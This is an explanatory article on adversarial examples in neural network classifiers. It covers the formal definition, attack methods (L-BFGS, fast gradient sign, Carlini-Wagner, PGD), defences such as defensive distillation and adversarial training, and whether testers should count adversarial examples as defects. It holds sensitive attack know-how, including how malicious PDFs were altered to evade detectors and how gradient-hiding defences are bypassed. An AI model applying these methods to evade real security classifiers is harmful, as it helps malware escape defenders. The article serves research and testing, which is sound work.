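# Adversarial examples as defects of neural networks: robustness requirements and test coverage

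## What an adversarial example is, and what testers mean by a defect

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a change to one pixel, and a medical record that a network classifies as positive until someone misspells two words. A human would read both inputs the same way before and after the change.

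Machine learning researchers study adversarial examples as a property of trained networks and as a security problem. Many software testers treat them as a class of defect, and many have judged coverage metrics (measures of how much of a system a set of tests exercises) by whether adding adversarial examples to the tests raises the metric. "Defect" has a fairly exact meaning in ordinary software, but that meaning is hard to apply to networks.

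### How a neural network classifies an input

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, the input is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network computes the label in layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A popular activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into 0. The activation function's output is called the neuron's activation.

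Huang and colleagues give a toy network with two input numbers, two middle layers of three neurons each, and two possible labels. For the input (0, 1), with their weights and all biases at zero, the sums in the first middle layer are 1, −2 and 1. Negative sums become 0, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The sums in the second middle layer are then 3, −2 and 8, which give activations of 3, 0 and 8. A last layer combines these activations into one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. Real networks do the same thing at a larger scale. The fifteen that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested in *DeepXplore* had 132,057 neurons in total.

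Developers choose the number of layers and collect the training data, which are inputs with known labels, but they do not set the weights by hand. An algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The network's rules result from this training, and Pei and colleagues point out that even the developers mostly do not know what those rules are.

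### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the label that the network returns on an input x, and c(x) for the true label, the one a competent person would give. Take an x that the network gets right, so that f(x) = c(x). Then fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that counts as small. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ such that

- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε (the change is within the budget),
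- c(x′) = c(x) (the true label is still the same),
- f(x′) ≠ f(x) (the network's answer is different, and so wrong).

Huang and colleagues use the same definition with different notation. They say they keep the word "adversarial" only for historical reasons. The definition describes a mismatch between a person and a network, and it applies whether or not anyone meant harm.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a picture of three pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.80), has two altered versions.

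| Altered picture | Change per pixel | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.60, 0.90) | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | √0.03 ≈ 0.17 |
| (0.35, 0.50, 0.80) | 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The picture with three small changes is within an L∞ budget of 0.12 but exceeds an L2 budget of 0.16, and the reverse is true of the picture with one larger change. So a value of ε is meaningful only if the norm is specified. The gap between the norms also grows with the size of the picture. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 still gives a distance of 0.1 in L∞, but 2.8 in L2. Another measure, L0, counts the changed pixels, so the distance in the traffic light example is 1.

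The condition on the true label is hard to check because no formula computes c. Researchers usually choose ε so small that the true label cannot plausibly have changed, then assume the condition holds. Huang and colleagues describe this step as an approximation of the human judge. The approximation fails if ε is too large. For example, enough change will turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a network that then answers "8" is correct.

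A network is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) define the property this way in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. If the network classifies x correctly, and the true label is the same for every x′ within ε of x, then the network is locally robust at x exactly when x has no adversarial examples.

The definition of local robustness does not include the true label, so a network that answered "cat" to every picture would be fully robust but useless as a classifier.

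One adversarial example refutes local robustness at x, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it, because the budget allows far more inputs than anyone can try. Proof requires formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check the whole region at once. When Huang and colleagues surveyed these methods, they found that the methods either handled small networks or gave approximate answers. Testing scales better, but it can't prove robustness.

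### Failures, faults and oracles

The testers' vocabulary comes from ordinary programs, so it is best to begin with one. A museum charges 10 euros for a ticket, and 5 euros for visitors aged 65 or over. A programmer writes:

```
age = int(input())
price = 10
if age > 65:
    price = 5
print(price)
```

The program charges a visitor of exactly 65 the wrong price, 10 euros. The museum's rule about age is a requirement, a statement of what the program must do, and the wrong price is a failure. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) uses "failure" in much the same sense, for when a system or part of it does not do what the requirements specify within the limits they set. The flaw that causes the failure is called a fault, defect or bug. Here, the fault is a > where the code should have >=. It is in the program even on days when no visitor of 65 turns up. It causes a failure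 for every visitor of 65, and adding the missing = prevents all of these failures.

To notice the failure, a tester has to know that 5 was the right answer. The rule that decides whether an output is correct is called a test oracle, and here the museum's price list can serve as one. According to SWEBOK, a standard guide to what software engineers should know, testing would be useless without a way to judge outcomes.

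When the network takes a green light for a red one, the failure is the wrong label. The oracle is harder to establish. People have labelled the pictures in the original data, so Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, treats the data as the oracle. But an altered picture has no label of its own, so the tester uses the original picture's label and assumes that a change within ε leaves the correct label the same. The alternative is an automatic oracle, but the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that one is hard to build for large numbers of new inputs without using machine learning again. Reusing the original label takes no extra labelling work, which is probably one reason why adversarial examples have suited testers so well.

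Zhang and colleagues define a machine learning bug as any imperfection that causes a gap between existing and required conditions, and they count robustness among the conditions that someone might require. They take the general notion of robustness from the IEEE's standard glossary of software engineering, which relates it to correct functioning under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Whether something is a bug therefore depends largely on what the people responsible for a system have required. The museum had a rule about age, but a developer who has promised only 95% accuracy on ordinary photographs has promised nothing about altered ones.

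The fault is even harder to find, because nothing in the network corresponds to the misplaced > sign. Seca notes that a model can misbehave even when the learning algorithm has no bugs. *An Annotation-based Approach for Finding Bugs in Neural Network Programs* (2021) presents a tool that generates tests for the code of neural network programs and looks for crashes. In discussing other kinds of bug, the paper distinguishes poor robustness, since finding it means testing the trained model and not the code. Repair also differs. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out that programmers improve a program by fixing the bugs that tests reveal, but typically improve a network by retraining it.

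Much of the literature on testing neural networks calls the failing input a "fault", perhaps because the fault in the network is so hard to locate. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, report that the term is now used for an adversarial example, any input that the network gets wrong, a coding error, or a badly chosen setting of the model.

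This looseness causes real problems when people count defects. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) points out that a failing input has many similar ones near it that come from the same defect. Pei and colleagues had already warned that tiny changes to one failing image yield many more failing images with the same root cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) partly solves this by grouping mispredicted inputs into clusters and counting each cluster as one fault. The clusters only approximate faults, but counting them separates the number of faults from the number of failures. A thousand adversarial examples are a thousand failures, but they may come from hundreds of faults or, as with a thousand 65-year-old visitors at the museum, from a single one.

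### Coverage in a program and in a network

Testers cannot try every input, so they use coverage criteria to measure how thorough they have been. Kim and colleagues adopt Ammann and Offutt's textbook definition, in which a coverage criterion is a rule, or a collection of rules, that imposes requirements on a set of tests. The simplest rule requires the tests to run every statement of the program at least once. Statement coverage is the share of statements they run.

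Testing the museum's program with a 40-year-old visitor runs four of its five lines, all but the one that sets the price to 5, so statement coverage is 80%. If the programmer had typed 50 instead of 5 on that line, this test could not have revealed the mistake. Coverage is useful because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, running a piece of code is a necessary condition for detecting the defects hidden in it.

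It is not sufficient. Adding a visitor of 70 brings coverage to 100%, and both prices are correct, but the fault is still there. A single test with a visitor of 65 exposes the fault with 80% coverage. So even in five lines of ordinary code, a set of tests with higher coverage can miss a fault that a set with lower coverage reveals.

In a network the trouble is worse. Written out, the code that classifies an input is about this long:

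```
for W, b in middle_layers:
    x = relu(W @ x + b)
scores = V @ x + d
label = argmax(scores)
```

Here W and V hold the weights, b and d hold the biases, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. Every input runs every statement, so a single image, even one of random noise, brings statement coverage to 100%. Everything the network learned is stored in the values of W, b, V and d, which statement coverage does not measure.

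Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of their fifteen networks, and in every case the inputs covered 100% of the lines of Python code. For the same inputs, neuron coverage (the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold) never exceeded 34%, and it was 1.5% or less on the three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to the *White Paper*, finer traditional criteria, such as coverage of decisions and of paths through the code, also reveal little about whether a learned component behaves correctly.

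Researchers responded with coverage criteria that look at the neurons inside the network, and many of them used adversarial examples to tell good criteria from bad ones. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) gives a typical argument that if a metric can gauge how well a dataset detects defects, it should rise when the dataset contains inputs that reveal them. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, as it does in ordinary software.

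Two questions remain. Are adversarial examples defects when nobody can identify a faulty line of code and perhaps nobody wrote down the requirement? And must a coverage metric for neural networks correlate with adversarial examples to be useful?

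## How research on small perturbations found adversarial examples and learned to measure them

Random changes to a picture seldom fool a good network, so researchers built methods to search for changes that do. They also used these methods to measure robustness, but many early measurements were too high because the searches were too weak.

Most methods for finding adversarial examples follow a gradient. For a picture, the gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the picture so that the loss rises, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Training also uses gradients, but to lower the loss on fixed pictures by adjusting the weights.

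### Malware in disguise

Spammers misspell telltale words and insert harmless ones, so people who build filters have long had to expect inputs meant to deceive them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, online copy 2017), wrote the deceiver's task as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be a classifier's score for a file x, where a positive score means "malicious". Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for the x that

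- makes g(x) as low as possible,
- while keeping d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed the file, and d_max is the most that d can be. Any file that scores below zero would pass. But a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that only just passes, so the attacker pushes the score as low as d_max allows.

The main experiment used PDF files, which the classifiers received as counts of each keyword in the file's internal structure. The search could add up to d_max keywords but not remove any, because adding an object to a PDF is easy, while removing one can corrupt the file. The altered file keeps its malicious code, so its true label stays the same. With altered pictures, researchers usually have to assume that the true label hasn't changed.

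Biggio and colleagues trained their classifiers on 500 files and set the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted counts, missed almost every malicious file once the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the search kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum.

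Neural networks looked much safer at first because the search stopped after a few steps. The network's score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary (where the answer changes), so the gradient there was close to zero. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, and many more malicious files got past the same networks. Several published defences later looked safe for much the same reason.

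The attacker did not need to know the classifier's weights either. In a second scenario, the attacker collected 100 files, had the target classifier label them, trained a substitute on those labels, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target almost as often as files made by attacking it directly.

A classifier with only two labels can mislabel an input in only one way. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on the field, describes an extension of attacks to many labels. The attacker accepts any wrong label in an error-generic attack and aims for a chosen one in an error-specific attack. Most later papers call these untargeted and targeted attacks.

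### Changes that people can hardly see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image classifier to ignore changes too small to alter what a picture shows. The networks they tried did not, and they named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues had fixed the size of the change and lowered the score. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that

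- makes ‖r‖₂ as small as possible,
- while f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l. They then searched over c to find a change that was about as small as possible but still produced the label l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported an adversarial example for every picture tried, on every network studied. AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich", although the changes were hard to see even when the altered pictures were placed beside the originals.

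Small adversarial changes can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measured the size of a change by its typical value per pixel, on the scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

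They then tested whether the examples depended on the particular network. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on the first half. They trained network C, which had the same layers as A, on the second half. The table gives the share of test digits that each network got wrong after changes computed to fool A.

| Change to the test digits | A | B | C |
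|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fool A (size about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

So adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network also fools another. The transfer rate depends heavily on the size of the change. The smallest changes that fooled A barely raised C's error rate from about 2% on unaltered digits, but the same changes made just over 1.5 times as large fooled C on 43% of digits. C was not trained on any of A's training data, so the failures cannot all be accidents of one training run.

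Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much AlexNet could amplify a small change to its input. For each of eight layers, they computed the largest factor by which the layer could enlarge a change, and got values from 2.75 to 11. The product of these factors, about 790,000, is an upper limit on the total amplification. A small enough limit would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. The researchers suggested penalising large factors during training.

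### The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be distributed like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a random draw almost never hits one. Other early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

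A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from an image's n pixels. To raise the score as much as possible while changing each pixel by at most ε, an attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Each change raises the score by ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight, so the total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

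An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Each pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so together the 784 pixels change the score by 3.92. If coin flips set the sign of each change instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is √784 × 0.005 = 28 × 0.005 = 0.14.

If the score started at 2 and the threshold were 0, the attacker could easily push the score below 0, but random noise would need more than fourteen times its typical effect. The gap widens with the size of the picture. With the same weights and the same ε, aligned changes to a picture of 56 by 56 pixels move the score by 15.68, while random ones typically move it by 0.28. The largest change to any pixel is 0.05 in all four cases.

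A neural network is not linear, but close to a given picture a straight line approximates its loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to find adversarial examples in a single step. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on a picture x with the correct label y. The fast gradient sign method changes the picture by

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Suppose the three-pixel picture (0.20, 0.50, 0.80) has the gradient (0.3, −2.0, 0.01), and ε = 0.1. The signs are +, − and +, so the new picture is (0.30, 0.40, 0.90). The third pixel moves as far as the second, although it affects J far less, because moving it by 0.1 as well does not increase the L∞ norm of the change.

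For a linear classifier, the step is exactly the worst change within the budget. One such classifier had a 1.6% error rate when telling 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network, which uses a different activation function from ReLU, misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional version, the usual type of network for images, misclassified 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixel values, so this ε is not directly comparable with the one used for MNIST.

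A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

The linear explanation also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share them. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the gradient sign direction and found a wide, unbroken stretch of wrong answers. They also found that a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network on 84.6% of the examples that fooled both, compared with 54.3% for a much less linear model. They concluded that linear behaviour causes a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

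Averaging several networks gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks, each with a different random start, and the group still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against the whole group. It also misclassified 87.9% of examples designed against just one of the networks.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the assumption behind the explanation. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. If the explanation were literally right, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The tests found them on different pieces, and the gradient sign direction crossed significantly more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that the assumption is false.

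Rejecting the linear explanation entirely seems too strong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from 1,000 test pictures to their adversarial versions, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score of the wrong label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They used a different attack, so their result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, but the score can rise at a fairly steady rate even when the path crosses many linear pieces. The sum of many small contributions probably explains much of why a small change can have such a large effect. It explains less about why training produces such weights, and other researchers have since looked for that cause in the data.

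### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, which lowered a small network's error on ordinary digits from 1.6% to below 1.2%. But making the examples with L-BFGS was too slow to be practical. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per picture, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples throughout training. They minimised the average of two losses, one on the original picture and one on its altered version, both with the original label.

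This adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, which fits the arithmetic above. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

But the 17.9% figure has a weakness, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same one-step attack they had trained it on. A network can learn to resist that attack without becoming robust to other changes of the same size.

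### The smallest change

Carlini and Wagner built a more thorough attack to find out how little an input must change before a network misclassifies it. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they chose a wrong label t and looked for the smallest change δ that produces it. They mainly improved how the search measures its progress toward t.

They worked with the scores Z that the network computes for each label, before it turns them into probabilities. In its basic form, their measure of progress is

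f(x′) = max( (highest score of any label other than t) − (score of t), 0 ).

Suppose that a picture of a 3 has a score of 9 for "3", 4 for "8", and less for everything else. If the target is "8", f is 9 − 4 = 5. It falls as the two scores approach each other and reaches 0 when "8" draws level. The attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where c sets how much the wrong label matters compared with a small change. If c is too low, the search leaves the picture almost alone. If c is too high, it rushes to the wrong label and makes a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner looked for the lowest c that worked, with 20 rounds of search and up to 10,000 gradient steps in each. A change of variables kept every pixel between 0 and 1.

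They tried seven versions of f. The best gave changes about three times smaller than the worst, which was the loss that earlier papers had mostly used.

Carlini and Wagner also built versions of their attack for L0 and L∞. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target labels, their L∞ attack always succeeded and needed an average change of 0.16. The fast gradient sign method reached the target only 42% of the time, with an average change of 0.26 when it did. On ImageNet, they could give a photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's value, a change nobody can see.

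If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.16, the nearest one is at most 0.16 away and may be closer. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on a network's robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out, and a lower bound requires a proof.

### A defence that hid the gradient

Carlini and Wagner used the attack on defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%. A network normally turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. With only two labels and scores of 8 and 5, softmax gives about 95% and 5%. Defensive distillation works like this:

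1. Train a first network, dividing its scores by a constant T, such as 100, before softmax.
2. Run it on the training pictures and keep its probabilities as new, softer labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those labels, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network without dividing.

The second network learns to make its scores about T times larger to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the scores and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the division is removed, scores of 8 and 5 have in effect become 800 and 500. The second label's probability is then about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer's 32-bit numbers round to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

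Defensive distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores before softmax instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every distilled network and every picture they tried. A month earlier, in a short paper titled *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they had reached a 96.4% success rate on MNIST with three minor changes to an existing attack, including shrinking the scores again before softmax.

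Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no security. That is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 change needed to fool the network rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60, but was still too small for people to notice. On both datasets, the defence had mainly stopped older attacks from finding adversarial examples.

### The worst case within a budget

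The smallest change differs from picture to picture, which makes it awkward to train against. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixed the budget and asked for the worst change inside it. They combined attack and training in one formula:

min over θ of the average, over labelled pictures (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

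The inner "max" represents an attacker looking for the change δ with the highest loss L, and the outer "min" represents a developer looking for weights θ that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss for a picture is small enough, no change within the budget can fool the network on it.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

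xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Each round is a small gradient sign step of size α. The Π is a projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.10 and α is 0.04. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.54 and then 0.58. The next step would take it to 0.62, but projection returns it to 0.60. The attack computes a new gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss.

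A repeated search can still get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several pictures, and it ended at many different points with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. The similar losses are good evidence that PGD is hard to beat on those networks, though the researchers acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

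They trained the network on the results of PGD attacks instead of the original pictures. The method needed large networks. Small ones sometimes returned the same label for every picture, which is robust but useless. Training on fast gradient sign examples with a large ε also failed, because the networks learned to handle that single step but had no robustness to PGD.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

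Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within ε. People would like to know the share that have no adversarial example within ε. The measured share is at least as high as the true one, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A better attack can only bring the measured share closer to the true one.

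Mądry and colleagues show this on fixed networks. Each column below is one PGD-trained network, and only the attack changes from row to row. Both budgets use the L∞ norm. The CIFAR-10 budget is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
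| PGD, longer | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

The network correctly classified 56.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures after the single-step attack and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD. The single step therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 10.3% of the pictures. The true accuracy under attack could be below 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited others to attack them.

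Adversarial examples made by attacking a different network are even more misleading. Mądry and colleagues attacked a copy of the CIFAR-10 network that had trained only on ordinary pictures, then tested the robust network on the resulting images. It classified 86.0% of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 45.8% when it was attacked directly. A tester using a ready-made set of adversarial examples might report the higher figure.

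Some reported accuracies are too high to be possible. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes, any classifier would get only about 10% right. The attack used to measure the 70% must have missed many adversarial examples.

Many defences failed because they blocked the attack's gradient and left the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the ways in which it arises:

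- The defence includes a step that has no usable gradient.
- It adds randomness, so the gradient changes from run to run.
- It feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, many times over, until the gradient vanishes or explodes.

Rounding is a simple example of a step without a usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Raising a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the picture unchanged. Raising the pixel to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and the network may be as fragile to such changes as it was without the defence. An attacker can get around the defence by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

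An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Researchers came to expect one in every evaluation. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences that had appeared at leading conferences and whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

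Researchers had identified five signs that a defence is hiding its gradient, and many began to treat a defence without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

Robust accuracy is still useful. A successful attack proves that the network misclassifies that picture, so low scores are more trustworthy than high ones. A high score deserves confidence only to the extent that testers tried hard to lower it. The same caution applies to the coverage-guided searches that testers later used, which also miss examples.

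### Robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy

On standard benchmarks, training for robustness reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on such pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Under attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 99.2% after ordinary training and 98.8% after PGD training. The strongest attack reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 89.3%, while a single gradient sign step reduced the ordinary network's to 6.4%.

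A robust accuracy figure also applies only to the norm and ε used to measure it. The robust MNIST network was trained with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just above that value. It kept quite good accuracy under L2 changes as large as 4.5, but some digits altered that much could confuse a person, so a wrong answer is no longer clearly a failure.

Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Their scores date from 2017, so they don't show the best that networks can do in 2026.

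## The view that adversarial examples are defects because they break a robustness requirement

The museum's ticket program was faulty because it broke the museum's rule about age. A developer can write a similar rule for a network, requiring that its answer for every picture in a given test set stay the same when each pixel changes by at most ε. An adversarial example for one of those pictures breaks this rule, and anyone can check that it does. This is the main reason many software testers treat adversarial examples as defects.

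### An oracle that needs no new labels

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) starts from an ideal requirement that the network agree with a perfect judge on every possible input. It rejects this requirement as impractical because there are too many inputs and human labelling costs too much. Instead, it uses a set of correctly labelled inputs. A new input x′ passes if the network gives it the same answer as some labelled input x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ b, where b has the same role as ε.

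Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation, because the known label of x spreads to everything near it. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel at least 26 values, which gives more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ altered images. A computer can check any one of them by comparing two answers.

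The comparison works even if nobody has labelled x. If a person would give x and x′ the same label but the network gives them different ones, at least one of the network's answers is wrong. Testers call a rule like this, relating the outputs of two runs, a metamorphic relation. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for 40° and 140°, and a tester can check this without knowing the value. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes metamorphic relations as a partial remedy for the lack of oracles in machine learning.

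The robustness requirement can't apply to every possible input. Suppose someone turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps no larger than ε. If the network classifies the first and last pictures correctly, its answer must change at some step, even though that step changes the picture by at most ε. Any useful classifier therefore breaks the requirement on some inputs, so the requirement has to specify which ones it covers, such as the photographs in a test set.

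It is also much easier to show that a network violates a robustness requirement than to show that it complies, which takes a proof. Even estimating robustness can be slow. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) used CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to fool a network. When any wrong label counted as fooling the network, CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on one graphics card. At that rate, the 10,000 test pictures would take about 133 days.

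### An accurate network that breaks the requirement

Suppose a developer trains a network on photographs of cats and dogs, and the dogs happen to be in slightly brighter light. The network learns to average all the pixels and to answer "dog" if the average is above 0.50. It gets 950 of 1,000 test photographs right. Among these, the dogs have averages between 0.50 and 0.55, and the cats between 0.45 and 0.50. The other 50 are dark photographs of dogs and bright photographs of cats.

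Now let ε be 0.06 in the L∞ norm, and assume that no pixel is too close to 0 or 1 to move that far. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a dog photograph by 0.06, even the brightest one drops from an average of 0.55 to 0.49, and the network classifies it as a cat. Brightening every pixel of the darkest cat photograph by 0.06 raises its average from 0.45 to 0.51. The attacker can change all 950 correct answers this way, although anyone can still see which animal is in each picture.

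| Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of test photographs classified correctly | 95% | Yes |
| At least 80% still classified correctly after any change within ε = 0.06 | 0% | No |

Another 10,000 photographs from the same source would again give about 95%, so more ordinary testing would not expose the problem. Real networks can come close to this, as Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network did after a single gradient sign step.

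Zhang and colleagues define the two properties separately. Correctness, E(S), is the probability that a system S gives the true label on future data. Robustness is

r = E(S) − E(δ(S)),

where δ(S) is the system after some disturbance, for example to its data. For the cat and dog network, r = 0.95 − 0 = 0.95. Despite the name, a larger r means a less robust system. A network that always answers "cat" has an r of 0, so a developer needs both requirements.

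Zhang and colleagues classify correctness as a functional requirement, which concerns what a system must do, and robustness as a non-functional one, alongside efficiency and fairness. They accept that a single cause can harm several of these properties, but argue that each shows up differently and should have its own tests.

### How testers came to write "adversarial defects"

Sun and colleagues introduced adversarial examples as a kind of bug in neural networks, putting "bugs" in quotation marks, and used them as a proxy for bugs in their experiments.

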